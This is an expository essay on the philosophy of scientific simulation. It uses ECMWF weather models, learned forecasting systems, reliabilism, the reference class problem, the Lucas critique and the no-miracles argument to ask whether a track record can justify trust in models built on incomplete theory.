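# Can predictive success justify trust in simulation models of complex systems without a complete theory?

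## How a simulation can predict without a complete theory

A computer simulation is a program that imitates the behaviour of a system, such as the atmosphere or an epidemic. Scientists first used simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics, just after the Second World War, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) lists fields from astrophysics to medicine that now depend on them. The program, called a *simulation model*, computes how a model of the system behaves. It usually does this in steps, taking the state of the system at one moment, working out the state a little later, and repeating.

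Few simulation models rest on a complete theory, meaning a set of laws from which one could derive the behaviour of interest without fitted or ad hoc parts. Most combine well-established laws with formulas that modellers adopted because they worked. A weather model, for example, computes the flow of air from known equations but represents clouds with fitted formulas. People still evacuate coasts and plan vaccination campaigns based on such models' predictions. They usually rely on a model's track record, meaning the past predictions that someone has compared with what happened. Philosophers and modellers disagree about whether, and under what conditions, such a record can justify trust when the theory is incomplete.

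### One forecast, step by step

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Reading, England, runs a model under the name Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS. The physics at its core is old and secure: Newton's second law for the motion of air, the first law of thermodynamics for its warming and cooling. Erfani (2026), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Weather Prediction*, sets out the equations that weather models build on these laws. The one for moisture shows where the theory runs out:

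∂q/∂t = −u ∂q/∂x − v ∂q/∂y − ω ∂q/∂p + E − C

Here q is the moisture in the air, u and v are the horizontal winds, and ω is the vertical motion, with pressure p used in place of height. The terms in u, v and ω describe wind carrying moister or drier air past a point, and a computer can calculate them from values it already has. E and C are evaporation and condensation, which depend on clouds and droplets far too small for the model to represent, so modellers have to supply these terms in another way.

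A forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call an analysis. ECMWF produces it using 4D-Var, a method that adjusts a recent short forecast to fit the latest observations, taking into account the expected errors in both. The starting point therefore depends partly on the model. Because each forecast starts from an estimate updated with new observations, errors in the physics build up over days rather than years.

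The program stores this state on a grid. ECMWF uses a horizontal spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels. A grid with that spacing has 6,599,680 columns, according to ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing. That makes about 900 million boxes, each with one value for each variable, such as temperature or humidity. A finer grid would capture more of the clouds. But doubling the resolution takes roughly eight times the computing power, according to *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026).

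Then the clock moves. In its simplest form, which Erfani uses to show the principle, the rule for a time step is

ψ(t + Δt) ≈ ψ(t) + (∂ψ/∂t) Δt

where ψ is any quantity that the model carries forward. If the air in a box is cooling at 0.6 degrees an hour, then ten minutes later it is 0.1 degrees colder, and the computer works out a new rate of cooling from the new state. Ten minutes was the step for forecasts on the 9 km grid when ECMWF scientists described their methods in *The Numerics of Physical Parametrization in the ECMWF Model*. At that pace a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 steps.

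At each step the model also needs values for E, C and the other terms that the grid cannot supply. They come from *parameterizations*. A parameterization is a simplified formula that stands in for processes too small or too complex for the model to compute directly. Cloud formation is a good example because the underlying physics is not mysterious. Vapour condenses into droplets where the air is saturated, at a relative humidity of about 100%. But a box 9 km across is not evenly humid, and part of it may be saturated and cloudy while the average stays well below 100%. The model holds only the average. In ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) new cloud therefore starts to form once the average passes a threshold:

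RHcrit = 0.8, where σ < 0.8

RHcrit = 0.8 + 0.2 × ((σ − 0.8) / 0.2)², where σ > 0.8

The symbol σ is the air pressure divided by the pressure at the ground, so it equals 1 at the surface and falls with height. Through most of the atmosphere, clouds begin at an average humidity of 80%, a threshold that does not follow from any law of thermodynamics. The threshold rises to 85% where σ is 0.9, about a kilometre up, and to 100% at the ground. A modified rule covers very cold ice clouds.

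The formula for rain contains more numbers of this kind. The rate at which cloud droplets merge into raindrops varies as N to the power −1.79, where N is the number of droplets per cubic centimetre. ECMWF sets N at 50 over the oceans and 300 over land, so for the same amount of cloud water, rain starts to form about 25 times faster over sea than over land. Real clouds vary much more than these two fixed values. But the large-scale winds respond to the combined heating and drying from all the clouds in a region, and a formula can be wrong about every cloud and still get that total roughly right. The model feeds the results back into the equations as E, C and heating, then starts the next step.

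Some of the numbers come from laboratory or field measurements, or from more detailed simulations. Others come from *tuning*, which means adjusting a model's free parameters until its output fits known data. One parameter in the IFS is the amount of cloud ice at which ice crystals begin to clump efficiently into snow. A 1983 study with a much finer grid, from which ECMWF adapted the rate coefficient in its formula for this process, used 10⁻³ kg of ice per kg of air. ECMWF uses 2 × 10⁻⁵, one-fiftieth as much. A lower value makes physical sense because averaging over a large box dilutes the dense patches where snow forms, but the documentation attributes the specific value to "model tuning". ECMWF also tuned the threshold for ice clouds, moving it halfway towards saturation to stop the upper troposphere from becoming too humid, and it already plans to revise that choice. Tuning affects the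 initial state too. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports a 16% cut in the error assigned to the short forecast in 4D-Var, chosen as a compromise among several measures of fit.

The output is a set of maps for the coming days. The quantities that most users look up (rainfall, cloud cover and the temperature two metres above the ground) come from the parameterized part of the model, so its fitted formulas do more than refine a forecast made by the well-established equations. ECMWF also runs 50 further forecasts with small changes to the initial state and the physics, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

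Last comes the comparison with observation. A raw error means little by itself, since in settled weather anybody can forecast well. Meteorologists therefore set the model against a simple baseline such as persistence, the "forecast" that the weather will stay as it is. *Forecast skill* measures the improvement:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) / (mean squared error of the baseline)

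Suppose a model's temperature forecasts have a root-mean-square error of 1.5 degrees and the persistence baseline has an error of 3 degrees. The ratio of the squared errors is 2.25/9, or 0.25, so the model's skill is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the baseline's error fell to 2 degrees in a quiet season and the model's error stayed the same, the model would score only 1 − 2.25/4, or about 0.44.

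Forecast error can fall because the weather has become easier to predict. Haiden and colleagues, whose published scores go back to 1981, found that the error of the six-day forecast had reached its lowest level yet in both hemispheres. More persistent weather had probably helped in the southern hemisphere, but in the northern hemisphere the error fell even though simply assuming that the weather would stay the same had become less accurate, which is much better evidence that the forecasts had improved. Forecasters often score a forecast against a later analysis, which is partly a product of the model, so ECMWF also scores forecasts against direct observations.

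Modellers use the scores to revise the next version of the model. In its May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF changed its cloud and convection formulas partly because the model had been leaving heavy rain stuck in one place (ECMWF, 2026). A model can predict without a complete theory in good part because it calculates the large-scale flow from known laws, fitted formulas supply the totals those laws need, and modellers revise the formulas when the forecasts go wrong.

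### Equations, rules and learned models

The IFS is an equation-based model. The form of its main equations and much of the reasoning behind its parameterizations come from theory, while many of its constants come from fitting. The roles of theory and fitting differ in other simulation models.

An agent-based model has no overall equations. It gives individuals a few rules each and lets them interact. The economist Thomas Schelling built a famous early example in 1971, in which members of two groups live on a chessboard and move to a free square if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a mild preference for similar neighbours produced full segregation. The model's theory is little more than a plausible guess about behaviour, and Schelling did not fit the original version to a particular city.

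Agent-based models made for practical use draw on far more data. *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, 2010) describes a simulation of smallpox in Portland, Oregon, with about 181,000 locations and a daily timetable for every inhabitant. The modelers took the timetables from a traffic model based on census data, then introduced some infected inhabitants and watched the disease spread. To turn a static picture of the city into a moving one, they also had to assume that some things stay constant over time. If people stayed at home on hearing of an outbreak, the timetables would no longer hold, and census data could not have shown how much they would change.

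A *learned model* relies most on fitting, because machine learning derives its rules from data rather than from theory. ECMWF runs one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS. Most learned weather models have the form X(t + Δt) = M(X(t)), where X is the whole state of the atmosphere and M is a neural network with fitted parameters. The network replaces both the equations and the parameterizations.

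Learned models still depend on theory. It shaped the choice of variables and, as Erfani argues, the idea of stepping a state forward in time, which learned models inherited from equation-based models. Theory also enters through the training data. Shipway and colleagues point out that most learned weather models train on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather in which a physics-based model has filled the gaps between observations. But the typical network preserves little of the structure of the physics. In the equations, vertical motion follows at each moment from the other variables, whereas most networks predict all the variables at once.

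A model that contains less theory can still make more accurate forecasts. ECMWF reports that the current AIFS, which contains less theory than the IFS, gives substantially better medium-range wave forecasts, and snow cover closer to observations. The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear, since some modellers now replace the hand-written parameterizations in physics-based models with neural networks.

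### Checking a model that nobody can follow

Engineers split the checking of a simulation into two tasks. *Verification* asks whether the program solves its chosen equations accurately enough, and *validation* asks whether the chosen model represents the real system well enough for its use. (Weather forecasters use the word "verification" for scoring forecasts against what happened, which in the engineers' terms belongs to validation.)

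To verify a simulation, modellers can run the program on a problem with a known exact solution. Such problems are usually simpler than the ones of interest, so modellers also refine the grid and shorten the time step to see whether the results converge. To validate the simulation, they compare its output with data, sometimes one component at a time. The philosopher Eric Winsberg objects that the two tasks can't be fully separated, because modellers sometimes choose equations precisely so that their faults cancel the errors of the numerical method. A good match with data is then evidence for the combination, but not for either part alone. A learned model has no chosen equations to solve, so verifying it means only checking the code, and trust in it depends almost entirely on validation.

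Neither kind of check lets anyone see how a particular result came about. A ten-day run of the IFS at ten-minute steps updates 900 million boxes 1,440 times, which makes well over a trillion updates, each involving many calculations. No person can follow all the steps that produced the model's output, a condition called *epistemic opacity*. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea, defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. He added that simulations are opaque in a stronger sense, because humans could never know all of those elements.

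Opacity is different from the lack of a theory. A simulation built entirely on exact laws would still be opaque if it were large enough, while Schelling's chessboard model has almost no theory behind it and anyone can work through it by hand with coins. A better theory might remove the fitted threshold from the cloud scheme, but it would not make a trillion updates any easier to follow. Researchers in some disciplines object to opacity more than others do. Economists largely avoid simulation because they regard working through a model's solution as part of understanding it, according to work cited by Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich.

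When nobody can trace the steps behind a prediction, trust in the prediction depends heavily on how closely the new case resembles the old ones. *Interpolation* is prediction for conditions within the range of the data on which a model was built or tested, and *extrapolation* is prediction for conditions outside that range. An ordinary winter storm over the Atlantic is interpolation for any current weather model. A climate warmer than any on record is extrapolation, and Shipway and colleagues count the behaviour of learned models beyond their training data among the main open doubts about them. One model can do both at once. The IFS rain formula comes from simulations of a single type of low, drizzling cloud, and ECMWF applies it to other types on the assumption that it does at least as well there as the formula it replaced. For those other types, the formula is extrapolating even when the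 model as a whole is interpolating.

### What there is to trust

"Trusting the model" can mean several things, and a track record supports some of them better than others. It can mean trusting a single forecast, such as heavy rain in Hamburg on Thursday. The model's average skill is relevant, but the model may handle Thursday's kind of weather badly, and the spread among the 50 additional forecasts may be a better guide than its average skill.

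A person may instead trust the model for a class of uses. Scores measure this kind of reliability most directly, provided that the class is narrow enough. After ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade, the model produced more tropical cyclones. Haiden and colleagues judged that this probably improved forecasts for deep cyclones, which the forecasts had underestimated, and probably worsened them for weak ones, which they had already overestimated. Someone who tracks major hurricanes should therefore draw a different conclusion from the upgrade than someone who counts minor storms.

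A person may also trust the model's explanation of why things happen. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a simulated thunderstorm that meteorologists study to learn why such storms sometimes split in two. For that purpose, the air currents inside the simulated storm have to be right, and a correct rainfall total does not show that they are. A tuned threshold for snow may produce the right snowfall because it offsets an error elsewhere in the model. This does not make the forecast worse, but anyone who took the threshold for a fact about ice crystals would be misled.

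There are four competing positions on what justifies these kinds of trust. The most permissive is that a sufficiently long and varied record of success is enough, whatever goes on inside the model. A stricter position is that the model must be based on known laws, because only they give a reason to expect past success to continue. Sceptics reply that nobody can validate a model of an open system, one subject to influences that the model leaves out, however often its predictions come true. The fourth position is that trust in a model is justified only for a stated purpose, and only if the model is shown to be good enough for that purpose.

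## The view that a record of success is enough

People who think a record of success is enough can admit that a weather model contains guesswork and still trust it as long as its forecasts keep coming true. The best-known defence of this idea is Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman was answering critics who found economic theory unrealistic because it treats people as selfish, lightning-fast calculators. He replied that a science of what is, as opposed to what ought to be, has the task of making "correct predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances". He argued that economists should judge a theory by how precise those predictions are, how much they cover and how well they agree with experience, without treating the realism of its assumptions as a further test.

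One of his examples was an expert billiard player, whose shots an observer can predict well by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the balls' paths, estimates the angles by eye and calculates instantly. Nobody believes that players do this, but the assumption works because anyone who could not reach much the same result in some other way would not be an expert. The fitted humidity threshold for clouds in ECMWF's weather model has a similar status.

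In the billiard example, though, Friedman offers more than a record of success. He gives a reason why a false assumption should keep working, which also implies that it would fail for beginners. He also discussed the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, which predicts well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. He thought people accept the formula because it works, but still have to specify where it works. Specifying this is hard in economics, where a "change in circumstances" may be a new policy that leads people to behave differently, a problem known as the Lucas critique.

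### From reliable processes to reliable simulations

Friedman was writing about how to choose between theories, but whether a person may believe one particular output is a question about justification. The theory of justification closest to Friedman's attitude is *reliabilism*. In 1973 the philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) developed a theory along these lines, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman meant to explain the standard that people already use. Someone with good eyesight, for example, is justified in believing that there is a tree ahead even if they know nothing about the retina.

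Goldman later illustrated the idea with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and is still there tomorrow, another good cup is more likely than if a bad machine had made the first one by luck. The machine's tendency to make good coffee is what matters, and past cups are evidence of that tendency.

This view is attractive for simulation because nobody can follow a trillion updates. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call their version *computational reliabilism*. They hold that a person is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, without anyone having to examine the steps in between.

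Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on one point by adding a second stage, at which a researcher who relies on a method must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. A traditional reliabilist requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anybody has shown that it is, and Durán and Formanek think this leaves out most of what scientists do. Their example is Schelling's model of segregation. If the program uses a faulty random-number generator to place the two groups on the board, its results deserve no trust, however well the rest of the code works. A researcher therefore needs reasons to trust the generator as well, and those reasons need support in turn. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

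The reasons come from four sources, which they treat as indicators of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Durán and Formanek regard these two checks as the strongest indicators because they draw on mathematics and, in validation, on data.
- **Robustness.** If models built on different assumptions agree, the shared result is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The epidemics peaked at nearly the same time in both, while the regional model infected 5% to 10% more of the population because it ignored the detailed pattern of contacts.
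- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Techniques have records of their own. A programmer simulating a computer network can draw on earlier cases in which a ring-shaped or star-shaped design did well or badly.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls in a believable range. On its own this is a weak indicator, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

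Durán and Formanek's list of reliability indicators offers less support than it first appears to for the view that success is enough. Only validation concerns the model's own track record. The history of implementations is about techniques, which may have worked in other models and for other purposes. Agreement between models is not success either, because models can share a mistake, and Ajelli's two simulations started from the same initial conditions. Durán and Formanek also give no way to measure how much reliability each indicator adds. They note that climate science has little data for validation and so relies more on experts, the source they rank low.

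Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, moves further from the idea that success is enough. He sorts the indicators of reliability into technical performance, connection with established science, and scrutiny by a community. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says the community's role is to keep a model's reliability open to challenge, audit and correction. Durán's main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs it scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised noise. Durán still denies that the network's classification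 would justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. Nothing in the network connects faces with what is known about crime, and criminality depends on laws and social conditions.

A follower of Friedman could reasonably reply that the network's record was too short and narrow to justify trust. The network had worked on one small collection of photographs, and Durán doubts that it would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set. The example therefore leaves open whether a long and varied record would be enough.

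### Why a model's other virtues depend on prediction

Some critics of modelling concede that models of complex systems predict badly but defend them because they explain past events, improve understanding, help people learn and prompt discussion. Symons and Boschetti (2012), in *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems*, argue that these benefits also depend on prediction. A flight simulator teaches a pilot to fly only if the simulated plane responds as a real plane would. A minister who tests policies on a model that predicts poorly has no more reason to expect useful lessons than a pilot who trains on an unrealistic simulator.

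Symons and Boschetti make a similar argument about explanation. To find out what caused a flood, modellers usually cannot run the program backwards, so they run it forwards from many possible starting points and look for those that lead to the observed flood. Any error in the forward runs carries over into the explanation, and several different pasts can lead to the same present. Symons and Boschetti conclude that, without additional information, people should trust a model's account of the past less than its predictions.

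They also ask less of a prediction than critics often do. A prediction is useful if it rules out futures that a decision-maker would otherwise have to consider. Nobody can forecast the weather in El Paso in detail weeks ahead, but people there can be confident that their pipes will not freeze in August. The practical question is which available method predicts best, and refusing to use a formal model does not avoid that choice. Boschetti, Fulton and colleagues point out in *What is a model, why people don’t trust them* that people facing a complex problem nearly always act on some expectation, and that mental pictures are also models.

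All this makes a strong case that a model that predicts badly is of little use for anything else. Symons and Boschetti go further and call predictive power the "sole test" of a model's adequacy. That does not follow, because a model with a tuned snow threshold, for instance, can forecast well even if its explanation is wrong.

### The inference, premise by premise

The reasoning from a record to trust in the next prediction has five steps:

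1. The model has made n predictions of a certain kind, and s of them came true within a stated margin.
2. The process that made those predictions is still in use.
3. The next prediction is of the same kind, and resembles the earlier ones in whatever affects the model's chance of being right.
4. Therefore the next prediction will come true with a probability close to s/n.
5. If that probability is high enough for the use in hand, a person is justified in relying on the prediction.

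The requirement that the process stay the same is already hard to apply to weather models. ECMWF's record spans decades, but the centre keeps revising its model. A reliabilist can answer that the reliable process is the centre's whole practice of forecasting, scoring and revising. That is reasonable, but it means trusting an organisation rather than a program.

The assumption of resemblance carries much more weight, and an old formula shows how much. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable a success is on the next trial after s successes in n trials. He assumed that the chance of success, p, is the same on every trial, that the trials are otherwise independent, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The answer is the average of p, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

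∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp / ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This is the *rule of succession*. With no trials it gives 1/2. After 10 successes in 10 trials it gives 11/12, or about 92%, and after 100 in 100 it gives 101/102, or about 99%.

Suppose a flood model has been right 98 times in 100. The rule of succession gives a probability of 99/102, or 97%, that it will be right about the next flood. Then engineers finish a dam upstream, and a hydrologist thinks there is a 50% chance that the dam affects how well the model works. If it does, the old record no longer applies, and the rule gives 1/2, as it does for zero trials. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 73.5%. A record a hundred times as long, with 9,800 successes in 10,000, would raise this only to 74.0%. A study that made the hydrologist 90% confident that the dam makes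 no difference would raise it to 92.4% without any new forecasts.

Dropping Laplace's assumption about the starting plausibility of p does not remove the problem. Modern statistics gets a similar guarantee without it, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. If someone fixes a model in advance and tests it on N cases drawn at random from some source, the model's success rate is probably close to its true accuracy on further cases from that source. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two differ by more than d is at most 2e^(−2Nd²). For 1,000 cases and a difference of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. The guarantee does not cover cases from a different source.

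### Reliable at what, and where?

Every prediction belongs to many kinds at once, and a model may have a different record for each. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose a model has made 1,000 rainfall forecasts for Hamburg and now forecasts heavy rain for an October day with a north-westerly wind.

| Class of forecasts | Record | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| All rainfall forecasts | 950 right of 1,000 | 95% |
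| Forecasts of heavy rain | 8 right of 20 | 41% |
| Forecasts of heavy rain in October | 3 right of 4 | 67% |
| Forecasts of heavy rain in October with a north-west wind | none made | 50% |

Each row describes the same model and the same forecast. The broad class has plenty of data, but most of its cases are unlike the one at hand. The narrow classes contain closer matches but hardly any data. The record alone does not determine which row to use. A meteorologist might choose the second, reasoning that the model handles convection badly and that the month matters little, but that choice relies on knowledge of rain and of the model as well as the record.

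Real cases show the same difficulty. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a reputation for success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, Durán reports, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. He concludes that a program may be reliable only locally. Durán also discusses a neural network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically correct because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care. The network reliably predicted what happens under existing treatment, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know what would happen without that care.

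One reply is to build the limits into the definition of reliability. According to Grote and colleagues, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman holds that a process needs to be reliable only in a local range of circumstances around the actual case. A measure of similarity fixes the range, which must be wide enough that a correct output is not an accident. This is a sensible account of reliability, but a user still has to know which similarities count, and perhaps nobody knows that for a model of a poorly understood system. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, concede that computational reliabilism does not settle the range of cases in which a model is reliable, and they leave that to be worked out for each application.

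A record of success is sometimes enough. AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning model that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeds across almost all of them. Biologists whom Buijsman and Durán cite attribute this to the essentially complete library of known structures for single protein domains, which means that a new protein usually resembles something in the training data. Because researchers have good evidence of this resemblance, they are justified in relying on the model's record. But AlphaFold 2 can also correctly predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain without the haem group, an arrangement that would never exist on its own in nature. Its record therefore supports trust in the shapes it predicts, but does not show that it has captured the process by which proteins fold.

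### The charge of brute induction

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues that a record of success alone cannot justify belief in the reliability of a deep learning model (a large neural network with many layers). He calls reasoning from past success alone "brute inductive considerations" and distinguishes two forms of it. The first is an appeal to the success of deep learning in general, which fails because nobody has counted researchers' unpublished failures. The second is an appeal to one model's accuracy on test data that its builders held back during training.

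Duede raises two difficulties for this more careful appeal. First, training often yields many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently in use, so a scientist can't tell from the score which of them they have. The models are too opaque for scientists to discard the bad ones by examining how they work. Second, extreme events in many fields are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a test set may contain plenty of odd cases and still miss most of the kinds that will turn up later. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, on grounds that philosophers have yet to describe properly.

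A strict reliabilist can reply that Duede confuses whether a model is reliable with whether anyone can show that it is. On this view, beliefs based on a model are justified if its outputs are mostly true over the relevant range, even if no one can show this. The reply is consistent, but it does little to help an official who has to decide today whether to evacuate a town. Durán and Formanek also cannot fully adopt it, because they require researchers to have reasons for thinking their methods reliable.

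They can say instead that their induction is not brute, because verification, robustness and expert judgement support it. That answers Duede, but they must then admit that success alone was not enough. Grote and colleagues doubt that the extra support always helps, because these indicators of reliability presuppose a field with settled standards for using a model, and learned models are disrupting those standards in medicine and criminal justice.

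The reliabilist's best answer comes from fields where people score a model while it is in use. ECMWF compares the forecasts it issues each day with the weather that follows. It hardly matters if another version of the model would have done equally well on old data but worse in practice, because the record belongs to the version in use. Frequent scoring also shows quickly if the model's forecasts are getting worse. It helps much less with extreme events, because even decades of daily forecasts include few of them.

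### Whether to treat simulations like witnesses

Everyone relies on eyesight and on what other people say without first collecting evidence that these are reliable. The philosopher Tyler Burge calls this an *entitlement*, a right to rely on a source without a supporting argument, other things being equal. He extended the idea to mathematical proofs done by computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms applied similar reasoning to simulations in 2014, arguing that warrant passes along a chain from mathematical principles, methods and experts to the output. Claus Beisbart argued in 2017 that because simulations are so complex and opaque, and embody the work of so many specialists, it is reasonable to trust them as we trust the senses or testimony, on the assumption that they work.

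If this is right, a simulation may deserve some trust before it has any record. Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject the idea. Burge's argument covers a computer that carries out a proof, because the computer adds nothing to the kind of warrant the mathematics already had, but a simulation adds approximations, tuned numbers and programming tricks, each of which needs support from experience. Trust in experts does not automatically extend to what they build, either. Even though mathematics is sound, people want evidence that a particular mathematician is good at it before they trust that person's calculations. Symons and Alvarado therefore ask for empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. This standard is stricter than the one Symons had defended with Boschetti, under which predictive power was the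 only test.

A reliabilist can accept most of this. A track record is the kind of evidence people want about the mathematician, so it matters more once the entitlement is lost. It is less clear that Durán and Formanek can avoid relying on entitlements, because a chain of reliable sources with no stated end looks much like the chain of warrants that Symons and Alvarado attacked.

Symons and Jack Horner raised a harder, statistical objection in 2014. They argued that errors in software are not scattered at random, so testing a sample of the paths through a program gives no assurance about the rest. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches already create more than a billion paths, far too many to test one by one. Alvarado adds that users of an opaque tool often need to know how it fails, and they cannot learn this from a success rate. The reliabilist can answer that forecasters score forecasts,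 not paths. A bug on a path that no forecast takes does no harm, and years of daily use test the paths that ordinary weather requires. But an unprecedented storm may send the program down a branch that no earlier forecast reached, and the record contains no evidence about what happens there.

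## The view that trust must rest on known laws

People who think trust must rest on known laws start from cases that a track record does not cover, such as record-breaking weather or the effects of an untried policy. A law holds even in cases nobody has observed, so a modeller can use it to work out what would happen in them. A regularity fitted to data may hold only under the conditions the data came from.

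The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the difference in 1944 with a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines can measure how the car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the accelerator. The formula will predict very well until somebody alters the engine or drives the car up a hill. An engineer who knows mechanics and understands the engine could calculate the new speeds before the drive. Some AI-safety researchers similarly ask for proofs of safety within a formal model of the world.

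### How a policy can destroy the regularity behind it

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that, over almost a century, wages in Britain had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists built similar relations into their forecasting models, and some concluded that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) agreed that these models forecast well over short periods but argued that they were useless for comparing policies.

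His explanation begins with a seller who sees the price of their own product rise. Perhaps demand for the product has grown, in which case it pays to produce more. Or perhaps all prices are rising, in which case the seller gains nothing. Since sellers cannot tell which has happened, they produce somewhat more whenever prices rise faster than they expected. Lucas's model is about output, but the argument is easier to follow with unemployment and some round numbers. Suppose that

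u = 6 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate in per cent, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. For decades inflation varies around 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment will find the formula u = 7 − 0.5π, which fits the old data and keeps predicting well. It implies that inflation of 8% would bring unemployment down to 3%, so the government tries it. If people close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, the result is as follows.

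| Year of the policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment by the old formula | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 6.5% | 3% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 8% | 7.25% | 3% | 5.6% |

Unemployment returns towards 6% and inflation stays at 8%. If the government had announced the policy and people had believed it, unemployment would not have fallen at all. The old formula is exactly right in the first year, so even a trial run would have seemed to confirm it. Lucas noted a similar pattern in real Phillips curves, which roughly forecast the start of the inflation of his time but missed the shift in the curve that followed.

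As with the flood model and the new dam, a longer record would not have helped. The slope of the relation can also change. In Lucas's model, sellers attribute a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any unexpected price rise to their own market, where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If the two variances are equal, the share is a half. If an erratic policy then triples σ², the share falls to a quarter, and the same surprise raises output only half as much.

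Lucas also applied the argument to a tax credit for firms that invest. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments use these credits to get firms to invest during a slump, which works best if firms expect the offer to end. Lucas calculated that if a credit were absent for five years on average and then lasted for one, it would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied.

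Forecasters kept correcting the models, which partly explains how the models could be wrong about so much and still forecast well. When an equation had missed in the same direction several times, forecasters shifted its constant to compensate. Lucas compared this to a method by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which a model's parameters drift at random and the forecaster keeps re-estimating them. If a parameter typically drifts by 0.1 each quarter, the next forecast is hardly affected, but after 100 quarters the typical drift is 1.0, and it keeps growing without limit. Forecasters can therefore have a good short-term record without knowing anything about the long run.

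Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions and estimate how their behaviour depends on the government's policy rule. He thought this could work only for rules that the public knows and understands. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* proposes a more modest change, which keeps an existing model but lets its expectations respond to policy. Neither approach is completely reliable. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon found that Lucas's own objection applies to his remedy. People with rational expectations would already have allowed for the chance that the policy might change, so an economist can't treat the change as a complete surprise to them.

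### Whether lasting success would be a miracle

The Lucas critique explains why someone might distrust a successful regularity, but the *no-miracles argument* is meant to explain why a successful theory deserves more confidence. Its best-known form comes from Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Applied to simulation, the argument is that decades of good weather forecasts would be an absurd coincidence if air did not obey something close to the equations in the model. If the equations are roughly true, they should also hold in weather that nobody has seen.

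One objection is that the argument ignores how many false theories people have tried. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate theories are roughly true and pass a long series of tests, and that 5% of the false ones also pass, through luck or adjustment. About 50 false theories pass along with the 10 true ones, so a theory that passes has about a 17% chance of being roughly true. The chance is higher if the tests are harder for a false theory to pass, and lower if modellers can tune a false theory until it fits.

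Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that scientists had later abandoned many successful theories. Augustin Fresnel, for example, treated light as a wave in an invisible medium, the ether. His theory correctly implied that a round object's shadow would have a bright spot in the middle, but the ether does not exist. Defenders answer that Fresnel's equations survived and that the ether played no real part in the prediction. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion, because success then supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. In a simulation with hundreds of interacting formulas, those parts can be very hard to identify. Some false parts of a model also contribute to its success, as the calculation of shock waves shows.

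### The picture of physics behind the demand

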